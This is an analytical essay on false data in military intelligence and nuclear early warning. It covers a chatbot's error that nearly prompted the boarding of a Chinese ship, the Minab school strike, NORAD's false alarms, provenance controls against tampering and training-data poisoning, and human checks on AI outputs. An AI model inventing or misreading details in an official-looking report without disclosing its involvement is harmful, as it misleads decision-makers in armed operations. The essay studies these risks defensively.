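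The second use of AI, in writing the report, may have done more harm than the first. A colleague who saw a chatbot's answer on an analyst's screen would recognize it and might ask where the information came from, but military officials are used to trusting reports in the standard format, which look like the work of people who have checked their sources. Earlier tests had shown that language models sometimes invent details, but the more important failure here was that the report's readers could not see that a model had been involved.

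This account rests on four unnamed sources. The reporters could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. They also did not explain what made officials look again, which would be the most useful detail for anyone trying to repeat the officials' success. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii-based command where the reporting on the manifest originated, did not respond to the reporters' questions.

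*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) is a summary of CNN's story by the news agency AFP, so it does not independently confirm the story. AFP added that US Central Command had not immediately replied to a request for comment. No official confirmation or denial seems to have appeared since.

It is also unclear what kind of mistake the chatbot made. CNN called it a hallucination, which suggests that the model invented something. But many industrial parts have both civilian and nuclear uses, and if the manifest listed one, the chatbot may have misinterpreted a real entry, as a hurried human analyst could have. One source said that the report "almost started a war", a judgment that depends on how China would have reacted to a boarding. There is better evidence that forces prepared an armed operation because of a false report, since several sources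 described the preparations.

Some of CNN's sources saw a wider problem in that different parts of the government use different AI tools, with no common standard for checking their output. Several sources said that young analysts were especially likely to trust the tools uncritically, and one said that similar errors had happened elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they fit the experiments in which people accepted wrong advice without checking it.

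The report about the ship was not a missile warning, and officials had more than a few minutes to examine it. Such a report could still affect missile warning because NORAD, by Bruce Blair's account, weighed strategic intelligence as heavily as its sensor data. A false report that an adversary was preparing to use nuclear weapons could therefore make officers much more willing to believe a false alarm. DIU's planned fusion software would present such reports and live sensor data together.

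### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a missile destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults among the dead, according to Egypt Independent. Other published figures are lower. Because US forces were using AI widely in targeting, many people suspected that AI had chosen the school.

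The US military's preliminary findings point to an old database error, according to The New York Times (2026). Investigators concluded that the United States fired the Tomahawk missile while attacking an adjacent naval base of the Iranian Revolutionary Guard. The school building had once belonged to that base, and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies much of the US military's targeting data, still labelled it as military. Officers at Central Command used that outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike.

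The change had been visible in satellite pictures for years. Between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up separating the building from the base, and the pictures also show new public entrances and play areas painted on the asphalt. The Washington Post found an outdoor play area on Google Earth from as early as 2017, in an analysis carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least one American analyst had noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. That tool had no link to the official target database, a system from the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual entry. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the database. A replacement for the database is years behind schedule.

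The Decoder also cites a report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019 and would probably have shown the play area, so its age alone does not explain the mistake. To catch it, someone would have had to check whether the building's label was still correct.

Several people had a chance to check the intelligence before the deadly strike on a school in Minab. Intelligence officers are supposed to compare older targeting data with newer imagery, and Central Command is responsible for verifying what it receives. The formal process for vetting the intelligence behind a target is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone started it. Three sources told CNN that officials had been warned repeatedly to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that skipping this step contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before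 deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

There is no good public evidence that AI misidentified the school. Investigators examined the possibility, and officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports much the same from former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. They said the compound would have come from a target list compiled by people over decades, and that human reviewers would normally have rechecked it in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Some of this describes usual practice rather than what anyone saw happen at Minab.

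AI was in use elsewhere in the campaign. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into what a Pentagon official called a "common operating picture", and proposed ways to attack. Anthropic's model Claude worked within the system. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times reports that it helped to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Neither account establishes whether the system proposed or ranked the Minab base, but in either case the wrong label predated the war by years.

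AI could have contributed indirectly by speeding everything up. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and former officials cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) think the humans behind such systems may be unable to keep up. That is a plausible reason why nobody checked the school, but the published findings do not report that it happened here. Another possible factor is the Pentagon's decision in 2025 to end a programme meant to reduce civilian deaths, partly through better mapping of where civilians were (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*).

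Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search would have turned up the school. That depends on what the AI could search. With access to public maps, it might well have flagged the building, but with only the target database, it would have repeated the "military" label, probably with confidence.

The full investigation remains unpublished. Central Command received its findings in April, and an official told reporters that the delay came from the need to trace failures going back years. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported that members of Congress had demanded the results in July. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon meant to withhold the report until after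 the midterm elections on 3 November. No release seems to have followed, so most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials.

The same kind of error happened long before military AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and an American air strike on the embassy killed three Chinese citizens.

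Minab is the least similar of these cases to nuclear warning because it involved choosing a target rather than detecting an attack. But both tasks are vulnerable to errors in the reference data that people and software use to interpret observations. A warning centre depends on satellite catalogues, archives of missile tracks and notices of foreign launches, and an entry that was once correct can become wrong if nobody updates it. The 2019 note in the Minab case also resembles Norway's letter about its research rocket, because in both cases the government had information on file that would have prevented the mistake, but the people who needed it did not use it.

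### Comparing the cases

| Case | Origin of the bad data | Where its origin was lost | Who could have caught it | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Overly broad classification rules and a silent IFF | A jet's flight path became a missile symbol | The crew, by waiting, or a headquarters with a fuller air picture | About a minute |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Identification equipment wrongly believed to be working | Friendly jets became "unknown" tracks | Others in the strike group who saw friendly tracks | About a minute for both shots |
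| Chinese ship, 2026 | A chatbot's mistake about cargo | AI put the finding into a standard report | The analyst, or any reader who asked for the source (officials did) | Unknown, but long enough to prepare a boarding |
| Minab, 2026 | An old military label on a school | Central Command received the label as current | The agency that kept the data, or Central Command's reviewers | Years, then a final review of one or two days |

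More time would probably have saved the Tornado. Having years to correct the label did not save the school at Minab, because the correction was in the wrong system. Officials dealing with the Chinese ship had less time but found the error because they asked how the report came to be written.

Four cases cannot show how often such systems fail, and they are not a fair sample. A shootdown or a strike on a school leaves public evidence, but there may be nothing to report when a reviewer deletes a bad target or an operator decides that a missile symbol is really an airliner. According to O'Connor, US forces had struck 13,000 targets in Iran by the end of the first month, but nobody has published how many wrong targets they removed from the list beforehand.

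Only the Patriot figures allow even a rough estimate of an error rate, and the rate depends heavily on whether one counts sorties or engagements. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or about one per 20,000. But two of their roughly eleven engagements in the war were against their own side.

The error involving the Chinese ship was caught before the boarding, and it became public only because people who knew about it talked to reporters. If the boarding had gone ahead, China would certainly have protested, but the public might still never have learned that a chatbot was behind it.

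## Controls on where data comes from

Officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship after learning that AI had helped to write the intelligence report. Engineers can build a similar check into a warning system by having software test where each message came from and whether it was changed in transit. NORAD began adding such checks after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and its repairs are still the best-documented controls on warning data.

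### The repairs of 1979 to 1981

After the false alarm of November 1979, NORAD built a second set of computers in Colorado Springs, away from Cheyenne Mountain, for testing. The test facility began operating in September 1980. According to GAO, it cost $16 million and did the same work as the 427M system, so engineers could deliberately overload new software without any risk to live warning. Hart and Goldwater described it as "electrically and physically separated" from the mountain, so no cable or switch could carry test data into the live system.

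GAO concluded that a false alarm like November's should not happen again, which was reasonable for software tests. But some test data has to travel over live equipment, however good the separate test facility is. The test that went wrong on 6 March 1980 linked live sensors and command posts, so a copy of NORAD's computers could not have replaced it.

The repairs that followed the June 1980 alarms dealt with NORAD's outgoing messages. One added a cyclic redundancy check, which detects accidental changes to a message. The sending computer treats the message as a binary number, divides it by an agreed number, and attaches the remainder. The receiving computer repeats the division and compares the remainders.

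The faulty chip makes a convenient small example. In binary, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010. Suppose the agreed divisor is 1011, which leaves a three-digit remainder, and that both computers add three zeros to the message before dividing. For a 0, the remainder is 000. If a fault then turns the 0 into a 2, the receiver calculates

0010000 ÷ 1011 → remainder 110

and sees that this does not match the 000 that came with the message. Real systems use longer remainders. With 16 binary digits, a thoroughly garbled message has about a 1 in 65,000 chance of passing.

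The check detects only errors introduced after the sender has calculated the remainder. In June 1980 the chip inserted 2s while the multiplexer was still assembling the message. If the multiplexer had calculated the remainder after that, the false message would have passed the check. Hart and Goldwater call the new check "end-to-end", which suggests that NORAD calculated the remainder earlier. NORAD also added programs that traced each message through its preparation and confirmed that the output matched the input.

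NORAD also made a simpler change that was probably just as valuable. It gave the line-check message its own format, which reported only the state of the line, so one wrong digit could no longer turn it into a warning. Genuine warnings also stood out more, because the lines no longer carried similar messages all day. NORAD installed monitors that sounded an alarm whenever a message with missile numbers went out, and a display that showed its staff what they were sending to the other posts.

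GAO adds that NORAD's commander now released all outgoing warnings. Together with the new format and the alarm, this rule let staff recognise a warning that the commander had not released. The rule alone would not have stopped the false warnings, because the faulty chip had turned routine messages that needed no approval into warnings. The extra step took time, but the other posts still received satellite and submarine-warning radar data directly.

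Technicians also inspected more than 400 circuits containing over 3,000 wires, and found errors in both the wiring and its documentation. The equipment therefore had problems besides the faulty chip, although Hart and Goldwater do not link these errors to any false alarm.

Bowsher told Congress in 1985 that NORAD had addressed the deficiencies behind the failures of 1979 and 1980, but that false events were continuing. Both statements can be true, because a new message format does not prevent a different fault or keep a radar from misreading a satellite.

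### Exercise markers and separate networks

Some test data has to pass through live equipment, so software must be able to recognise it. A message can carry an exercise marker, a field that indicates whether its contents are real. NIEM's *mo:OPEXCodeSimpleType*, part of a US government standard for exchanging data, provides codes for exercise, operations or reality, reconstruction, simulation, test and training. The simulator sets the code, every program that handles the data copies it, and the display either shows the code or keeps the simulated track off the live screen.

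A marker that labels a track as simulated is useful only if every program that handles the track copies it. If each of ten programs in a chain preserved the marker 99.9 per cent of the time, about 1 per cent of simulated tracks would arrive without it. In an exercise with 10,000 simulated tracks, that would be about 100.

Designers also have to decide how the software should treat an unmarked track. A lost marker can cause a false alarm if the software assumes the track is real, or hide an attack if it assumes the track is an exercise. The safer rule is to mark live data as well and show anything without a marker as unknown. A related list, NIEM's *cbrncl:SystemOperatingModeCodeSimpleType*, includes "unknown" among a system's operating modes.

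There is no public evidence that US missile-warning messages use these codes, although the 2011 Strategic Command instruction required a spoken marker in voice reports.

Separating networks is a stronger control than marking data, because it works even if a program ignores the marker. The test network either has no connection to the live one or connects through a guard that passes only approved kinds of message. Armed forces already use such guards between networks of different secrecy levels. Kimmich (2022), an officer presenting the Space Force's data work, listed these guards and provenance among its core competencies. The list describes the organisation's aims and skills, and is little evidence of how far any warning system has put them into practice.

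### Signatures and lineage records

A cyclic redundancy check does not protect against deliberate tampering, because anyone who alters a message can calculate a new remainder to match. A digital signature lets the receiver detect such tampering. The sender's computer reduces the message to a short fingerprint, called a hash, which changes if even one digit of the message changes. The computer uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature, and the receiver checks the signature with a matching public key. If the signature is valid, whoever holds the secret key signed exactly this message.

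A signature can keep test data out of a warning system only if test equipment has different keys. If the test computers of November 1979 had held only a test key, the live displays could have rejected everything they sent. If the testers ran the scenario on the operational machines, as Smith reports, those machines would have signed the simulated missile data with the live key. The signed part of a message also needs a time or serial number, because otherwise the system would accept a recording of an old warning.

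Militaries routinely encrypt their links, which makes it hard for an outsider to insert a false message. But this encryption protects data only until the next machine decrypts it, whereas a digital signature can stay with the data as it is stored and sent on.

*AI Data Security* (2025), written by the US National Security Agency with other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends signatures that quantum computers could not forge. It also recommends that anyone who revises a data set sign the revision, and that organisations log the data's path in a signed ledger that allows additions but no changes. These recommendations are not compulsory. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, encourages owners of national security systems to review them.

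Sensor fusion combines detections into a track that no sensor sent. The fusion software can sign this track, but its signature does not verify the original detections. A lineage record lists the inputs to each fused track, their signatures, and the version of the software that combined them, so an officer or another program can trace the track back to the sensors. If two apparently separate reports come from one radar detection, the software can count it once.

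Intelligence reports could carry the same kind of record. If the report on the Chinese ship had included one, its readers could have seen that the central claim came from a chatbot. However, a list of inputs does not show how much each one influenced a learned model's conclusion.

NATO (2014) issued a standard format for exchanging tracking data that includes a "lineage class", apparently for recording how tracks relate to earlier ones, and published revised editions in 2021 and 2022. The standard is meant to let allies share tracks, and its existence does not mean that any nuclear warning system keeps lineage records.

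Recent American documents suggest that many of these controls are still under development. In January 2026 the Space Development Agency's *Secure Multi-Source Data Fusion Environment for pLEO Constellations* invited proposals for software to combine data from many low-orbit satellites on "zero-trust" principles, which require checking every user and machine, even inside the network. The U.S. Space Force's *USSF accepting proposals for fifth research opportunity under the USSF University Consortium* sought university research on data trust, with an August 2026 deadline. DIU's request for fusion software, published the following month, requires the output to include provenance. These agencies are asking for things they lack or want to improve, though classified systems may already do more.

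### Registers of training data and models

A register applies the same record-keeping to machine learning. Each data set gets a hash and an entry that records its source, labels and any later changes. Each model version gets an entry that lists the data, code and test results behind it. If an analyst discovers that staff stored an exercise from three years ago as real launches, engineers can look up which versions of a false-track filter were trained on it and return to an earlier one. Without a register, they would have to guess which versions were affected or retrain them all.

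The register would not have found the bad label, because a wrong label can still have a valid signature. The NSA therefore also recommends checking before training that the descriptions attached to data are complete and consistent. If the training database fails its certificate check, the NSA advises stopping the training run and auditing the whole database.

NSA also suggests using software to remove statistically unusual data before training, since poisoned examples may stand out. This advice would need changing for missile warning, because real events are already rare among missile tracks and the first recorded launch of a new missile may look very unusual. Automatic removal could delete the examples most useful for training a filter, so a person should check unusual data before deleting it.

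NSA also suggests using speed to tell natural changes in data from attacks, since natural changes are usually gradual and attacks are abrupt. But one of its own examples of natural change, a data feed switching from miles to kilometres, would happen all at once, and new satellites or ground software could cause equally sudden changes. The rule may be useful for a commercial website, but a warning centre would do better to check its maintenance log before suspecting an attack.

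It is unclear whether any nuclear warning system keeps such a register. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that poisoned training data or tampered code could create hidden weaknesses in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The United States lacks a standard method for assessing such risks, so the paper proposes that the Pentagon and the nuclear weapons agency write one.

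### Training on live equipment

These controls are hardest to apply during exercises that mix simulated and real tracks, but armed forces have good reasons to run such exercises. Curtiss-Wright's *A Single TDL Solution For Training and Battlefield Operations* (2023) argues that crews learn to respond automatically when they train on their operational data links, at sea and among colleagues doing real work. The company has an interest in this conclusion because it sells such equipment, but the argument is plausible. Patriot crews trained on unrealistic threats in 2003 and did not learn to spot false alarms.

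The US missile-defence network has a built-in function that lets commanders train, test and rehearse while the system is "on alert", according to the Missile Defense Agency's *Command and Control, Battle Management, and Communications (C2BMC)*. Lockheed Martin's *Evolving Multi-Domain Missile Defense Increasing C2BMC Capability* lists this function among the company's improvements to the network. The network directs defences against missiles and is not the nuclear warning system, but a mistake in it could have similar causes.

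Simulated data also enters the Space Force's Unified Data Library, a shared store of sensor data. Kimmich reported that the library supported a 2021 experiment in which forces responded to simulated enemy missiles. The software company a.i. solutions sells a simulator that imitates more than 200 sensors, adds realistic errors and noise, and publishes the results to the library in real time. The more realistic this data is, the harder it is to distinguish from real data by its content, so any program that reads the library has to rely on the label to identify it as simulated.

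On 5 March 1980, a radar's computer matched a simulated target to a real one and passed the result to NORAD. Such a track is hard to label. If software marks it as an exercise, a real missile that resembles a simulated one could disappear from the live picture, but marking it as real can let the simulation cause a false alarm.

A lineage record lets the software remove simulated inputs and recalculate a track from the remaining data. This works for a simple formula, but a learned model that remembers earlier data might still be affected by the simulated inputs after their removal. It is probably safer to run two copies of the model throughout an exercise and give one only live data. That would need more computing power, and someone would have to keep watching the copy that receives only live data.

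NORAD was running an exercise on 11 September 2001. *9-11*, a draft reconstruction from recordings made at NORAD's north-eastern air defence sector, reports that simulated radar tracks appeared on live screens at about 9.30 a.m., while staff were searching for a hijacked airliner. The officer in charge ordered everyone to turn off their "sim switches", and the order went out to the tracking staff in under ten seconds. NORAD called for an end to all exercise inputs about 40 minutes later.

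The reconstruction concludes that the simulation did not interfere with the response, and the timing supports this. Staff knew about the exercise and could each remove the simulated tracks with a switch, while the officers who saw the false attack in November 1979 had neither advantage. But in the recordings, someone asks, apparently as a joke, whether the hijackings were part of the exercise. Mixing real and simulated events can make people doubt a real emergency as well as believe a false one.

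### Which control would have stopped which alarm

The entries below are inferences from the published accounts, since nobody has rerun these incidents with the controls in place.

| False alarm | Separate test system | Exercise marker that software enforces | NORAD's 1980 message checks and line-check format | Digital signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moorestown test tape, 1962 | Yes | Probably | No | No |
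| NORAD test scenario, November 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the test machines had no live key |
| Radar test, 5 March 1980 | Yes, if it had no link to NORAD | Only if the marker survived the match with a real target | No | Only if simulated data had its own key |
| Satellite test, 6 March 1980 | No, because the test used live links | Yes, if the simulated data carried it from the start | No | Probably not, because the station would have signed the data as real |
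| Faulty chip, May and June 1980 | No | No | Yes | Yes, if applied before the data reached the chip |
| Hawaii drill, 2018 | No | Possibly, but staff missed the spoken one | No | Yes, if the alert software had required a signed warning |
| Moon, 1960; falling rocket, 1979; Kuril launch, 1980; Soviet satellite, 1983; Norwegian rocket, 1995 | No | No | No | No |

No single control would have stopped all six of the alarms that began with test data, a drill or a fault. An enforced marker works best against test data, but it would not have stopped the alarm caused by the faulty chip, which corrupted a message that was not part of an exercise. None of the controls would have stopped any of the five alarms that began with a real signal.

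A signature on the satellite's data would not have exposed the 1983 Soviet alarm as false. It would have correctly shown that the reading came from the satellite and that nobody had altered it, but the satellite had detected sunlight rather than missiles. The records that NSA recommends for tracing images and other media have the same limit. According to its guidance, they do not by themselves show whether content is "true". If a screen showed only the word "verified", it could mislead an officer into thinking that the attack was real. The label "sent by this satellite, unaltered" would be more accurate.

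Some software checks the content of data as well as its origin. Space Operations Command's *CODA enters trial period with Space Delta 2 approval* describes a tool that compares commercial observations of objects in space with data already in the Unified Data Library. The U.S. Space Force's *Space System Command's Consolidated Operational Data Archive* reports that the tool was approved for an operational trial in July 2024. This approach suits satellites, whose orbits are predictable. It would be much less useful for missile launches, because a surprise attack would not match anything already in the library, and a false reading might agree with an earlier mistake.

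Controls on origin still help with real sensor signals, because they narrow what people must check. If an officer knows that a warning is not an exercise, a faulty message or a second copy of the same report, they only need to work out whether the sensor misread something. They can then check the position of the sun or the list of falling debris. Petrov, by contrast, had to consider a fault in the computer as well as a mistake by the satellite.

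Better controls can also make agreement between sensors much stronger evidence that an alarm is real, because faults in data handling are the ones most likely to affect both sensors. In an example where two sensors share a tenth of their false alarms, an alarm from both has only about a 9 per cent chance of being real. If the shared false alarms come from common computers and links, and better controls remove nine in ten of them, the chance rises to about 47 per cent, even though most of each sensor's own mistakes remain.

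### Cost, delay and the risk of blocking a real warning

According to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD got the approvals for its test facility in less than two months, rather than the usual 12 to 18, because senior officials recognised the need. The facility's $16 million cost was high for a response to a false alarm, but low compared with the cost of the whole warning system.

Changing the main computers took far longer. In 1982 the Pentagon promised replacements by 1987, but by 1985 the date had slipped to 1992 at the earliest. Bowsher said the 427M system did not keep its functions separate, which made its software very difficult to change. Adding an exercise marker or signature to a message would require this kind of software change in every program that handles the message.

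GAO's *Attack Warning* (1991) found that modernising the computers would cost more than $1.9 billion, although the Air Force had told Congress it would cost $1.58 billion. In 1988 the Air Force adopted a new standard for exchanging messages, then postponed it within months because money was short and the conversion would have delayed the programme by about a year. The Air Force therefore kept spending money on old message formats that it planned to discard. Controls on data are similarly easy to postpone because the system appears to work without them.

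Satellites are hard to change after launch. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reported in October that the Space Force had retired the last two satellites of a 1970s programme. Satellites that old probably could not sign their data, and nobody could fit new hardware in orbit. A ground station can sign the data when it arrives, but this protects the data only from then on. The Space Force is preparing to field new satellites, which gives it a chance to add signatures at the source.

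Checking a signature takes a modern computer a fraction of a millisecond, but sending one over an old link can take much longer. One quantum-resistant method that the US government standardised in 2024 produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, each of which would take about eight seconds to send on a link that carries 2,400 bits a second. That delay is tolerable once in a half-hour missile flight, but it would be a serious problem if every update on a submarine-launched missile needed its own signature.

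A strict control could also block a real warning. Signature checks can fail without any tampering, for example because a certificate has expired or a clock has drifted. NSA advises discarding downloaded training data if its hash does not match, which is sensible because engineers can download it again. Discarding a live warning because it failed a check could mean missing an attack. It would also give an enemy an easy way to block a sensor's warnings, by corrupting its messages just enough to fail the check.

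The controls can themselves block warnings from several sensors at once. Suppose two sensors each miss one attack in a hundred, independently, so both miss about one in 10,000. If both depend on a signature service that is down one day in a thousand, and the software discards everything it cannot verify, the system would miss about 11 attacks in 10,000. A better design would show the officer the unverified warning and which check had failed, and provide another way to contact the sensor site. It should not let an unverified warning trigger anything automatically. The officer might still have only a few minutes to decide whether the certificate or the warning was at fault.

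## Human checks on a warning

An officer with a few minutes to judge a missile warning can make several checks, each of which catches only some mistakes. The officer can compare the processed display with raw sensor data and telephone other command posts to ask what their screens show. The officer can also consider whether the reported missiles make sense as an attack and whether any country has a reason to attack that day.

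Comparing the warning display with the direct sensor feeds is the quickest check. It took officers about a minute in November 1979, and it exposes false data that enters anywhere between the sensors and the display. It doesn't help when the sensor data itself is wrong, as when a satellite registers sunlight as a missile.

A telephone call between command posts can expose a fault in one post's screen or line. On 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's staff called NORAD about the missiles on their display, and Hart and Goldwater write that NORAD's staff had no indication of any launch. A call is much less useful when the same error has reached every post.

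How an officer judges the pattern depends on what he or she expects an enemy to do. Petrov thought five missiles were too few for an American attack, while Russian officers in 1995 feared that a single missile could be the start of one. Both views were reasonable, but they would lead to opposite conclusions about a warning of only a few missiles.

The political situation is the only thing an officer can weigh before an alarm sounds. It proves little by itself, because a country planning a surprise attack would try to keep the preceding days calm, and chips fail in tense weeks as well as quiet ones. It is more useful for deciding how much other evidence to require. A submarine attack may leave only three or four minutes, in which an officer might have time to compare the feeds and make one call.

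### Comparing the feeds before alerting the bombers

After the two false alarms of June 1980, Strategic Air Command required its duty officer to compare data received directly from the sensors with data from NORAD before alerting the bomber and tanker crews. Hart and Goldwater call this an interim change that applied "under most conditions", but do not list the exceptions.

The new rule would probably have kept the crews in their barracks on 3 June, because every false missile report that night came through the circuit from NORAD, while the direct feeds from the satellites and coastal radars showed nothing. The rule's drawback is a short delay. If bombers have three and a half minutes to escape a submarine's missiles and the comparison takes a minute, it uses more than a quarter of that time.

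Conversely, the direct feed can show missiles when NORAD's display shows none. That could mean that a sensor has given a false reading that NORAD has already dismissed, or that NORAD's computers have failed during a real attack. Hart and Goldwater do not say what the officer should do then, but starting the engines would be a sensible precaution.

### Keeping assessment apart from response

Hart and Goldwater found the organisation of missile warning disturbing. Strategic Air Command managed the sensors, a second Air Force command ran the computers and communications, and a third developed new equipment. NORAD's commander had operational control and interpreted the data. The senators found no evidence that this arrangement had contributed to the June alarms, but they thought it was bad for management and wanted one commander to look after all the equipment.

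Strategic Air Command was an obvious candidate to manage the warning equipment. It would then have judged whether an attack was under way and also managed the bombers and missiles used to respond. Senators Hart and Goldwater asked a number of people whether one command should do both jobs, and none thought it should. The jobs involve different considerations, and a single command would have to do both at a moment of "incredible tension and pressure". The senators therefore recommended keeping the two responsibilities separate, whoever managed the equipment.

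Incentives are a good reason to separate the assessment of a warning from the command of forces. A commander who waits too long may lose the bombers on the ground, so has reason to act on weak evidence. An assessor with no bombers to save can concentrate on whether the warning is true. On 3 June, the command with the bombers started their engines, while the command assessing the warning reported that its sensors showed no missiles.

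That is only one incident, and the senators acknowledged that there had been "little or no formal study" of the question. They called the case for separation an "intuitive conclusion" and asked for more work on it. Separation also adds a handover between two staffs when minutes matter. The broad division still exists. NORAD assesses attacks on North America, and US Strategic Command directs the nuclear forces.

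Software could erode the separation between assessing a warning and planning a response, even without a formal change to the organisation. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, warns that leaders could receive a menu of countermoves devised by algorithms. If the same program also rated the warning, an officer might see a probability of attack beside a list of responses, each with a deadline, and start choosing among the responses before deciding whether the attack is real.

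### What AI does to each check

Software can compare the feeds continuously and flag a mismatch, or a sensor that has stopped working, before an officer would notice. But the comparison is useful only if the feeds are separate. In 1980 they split before the data reached NORAD's computers, so comparing them could expose a fault in those computers. If a learned model now processes satellite data at the ground station, the "direct" feed and the processed one will both contain any mistakes the model makes, and comparing them can reveal only errors introduced later.

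The same problem affects calls between command posts. Four duty officers can correct one another if each has looked at the sensor data, but if they have all read the same model's summary, their views may sound like four independent opinions when they have only one source. Hearing the others agree may also make each officer more confident than he or she would have been alone.

Software might improve the check on patterns by comparing the reported missiles with many possible attacks, including small or strange ones that an officer might dismiss. But a fluent summary could also make a meaningless sequence of numbers sound like a plan.

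The political check has a subtler problem. In the earlier example, a crisis made an attack a hundred times more likely, and one alarm then implied a chance of about 50 per cent. A fusion model that includes intelligence reports might give that figure, having already allowed for the crisis. If the officer then raises it because of the crisis, the odds go up a hundredfold for a second time:

1 to 1 × 100 = 100 to 1, or about 99 per cent.

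The officer has made no obvious mistake, because the display did not show that the number already accounted for the crisis. A better display would show the strength of the sensor evidence for an attack separately from the estimate of the political situation.

AI's clearest benefit is the time it saves, but people have to be allowed to use that time. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, note that faster processing could give leaders longer to respond. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that AI will shorten decision times until people have to rely on it to keep up. The same software could have either effect, depending on whether commanders use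 the time saved to check the warning by telephone or plan to act sooner.

### Designs that keep the checks independent

A raw feed that bypasses the model is the only one of these designs with a track record in real alarms. Direct sensor data showed that the attacks reported in November 1979 and June 1980 were false. To expose a learned model's mistakes, the feed would have to branch off before the first learned model and be processed only by simple, fixed rules. It would contain many false events, so officers would consult it only to check a warning.

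People can lose the habit of reading a display they seldom use. Pilots in a simulator have shut down a healthy engine despite having good instruments. It might help to make the officer enter what the raw feed shows before the system accepts a confirmation. This would take a few seconds and prevent the officer from skipping the check by accident.

In another design, the officer gives a judgment before seeing the model's. The aircraft-recognition experiments, in which people answered before seeing the advice, provide some indirect evidence for it. When the AI was wrong, West Point cadets seldom switched to its answer. The radiologists who saw a wrong rating alongside the image did much worse, but the tasks and the people were too different to attribute that gap to when the advice appeared. A proper test would give the same warning staff the same cases in both orders, and no such test has been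 published.

The design also has drawbacks. An officer who has committed to an answer may cling to it even when the model is right, and a submarine attack may leave no time for two rounds of judgment. To avoid the delay, one command post could work from sensor data alone while the others use the model, and someone would have to explain any disagreement between them. Recording the first judgment would also preserve what people thought before they knew the answer, which investigators of the 1983 alarm had no record of.

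Neither design catches a real launch that a filter has rejected, because the officer never sees a warning. Staff could review a random sample of rejected tracks, but real launches are too rare for this to work well. With five real launches a month, a filter that wrongly rejected 1% of them would reject one about every 20 months. If staff reviewed a tenth of all rejected tracks, they would find one of these launches about once every 17 years.

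Instructors can get around this by planting errors. They can hide recordings of real launches among the rejected tracks, or put a false claim into a summary, and count how many the crew finds. Airport security similarly uses software to insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. The thesis experiment on nuclear crises gives some reason to think that seeing such mistakes makes people more careful, at least for a few minutes.

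Drills would also let commanders estimate how often a crew misses errors. If a crew caught 59 planted errors in a row, commanders could be 95 per cent confident that it missed fewer than one in twenty. At one planted error a week, this would take a single crew more than a year. Ten crews together could do it in six weeks, but the result would describe their average miss rate.

A planted error is test data, however, and test data in a live system caused the false alarm of November 1979. The safe place for these drills is a separate console fed with recordings. Crews would then know that nothing on the screen was real and might check it more carefully than on an ordinary night, so the results would probably overstate how well they normally catch errors.

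### Disagreements over policy

AI could plausibly help by sorting data faster, reducing false tracks and detecting faults earlier. Kimball quotes two heads of US Strategic Command who expect AI to help. In 2024 the commander at the time said that advanced AI gives "decision advantage", and in March 2026 his successor called AI and machine learning "integral" to the command's mission. Neither remark, as quoted, is about false alarms. Britain, France and the United States have also argued that AI's benefits get too little attention. All three promise human control, but none has published data on how often its warning staff catch the software's mistakes.

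Others would restrict what AI does. Kimball wants early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch authority, and would not let software select targets for nuclear weapons. Physical separation is a strong safeguard against a program starting a war directly, but it would not protect against a president who believes a false warning, which is why Kimball also wants other changes. He quotes Shanahan's view that language models are "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. Models have improved since Shanahan wrote that in 2025, but there are still no real nuclear attacks to train them on.

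The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting at which more than 60 specialists discussed what limits to place on AI. Participants thought that using AI to combine early-warning data might make accidental errors more likely, but that AI could also improve the analysis of surveillance data. Some said it would be unacceptable to compromise existing fail-safes. The policy options drawn from the meeting include favouring uses such as maintenance and finding software vulnerabilities, and avoiding "function creep", in which a tool approved for a minor job is gradually given a more sensitive one. They also include testing how well people and AI perform as a team, because evidence of that performance is what the public record most clearly lacks.

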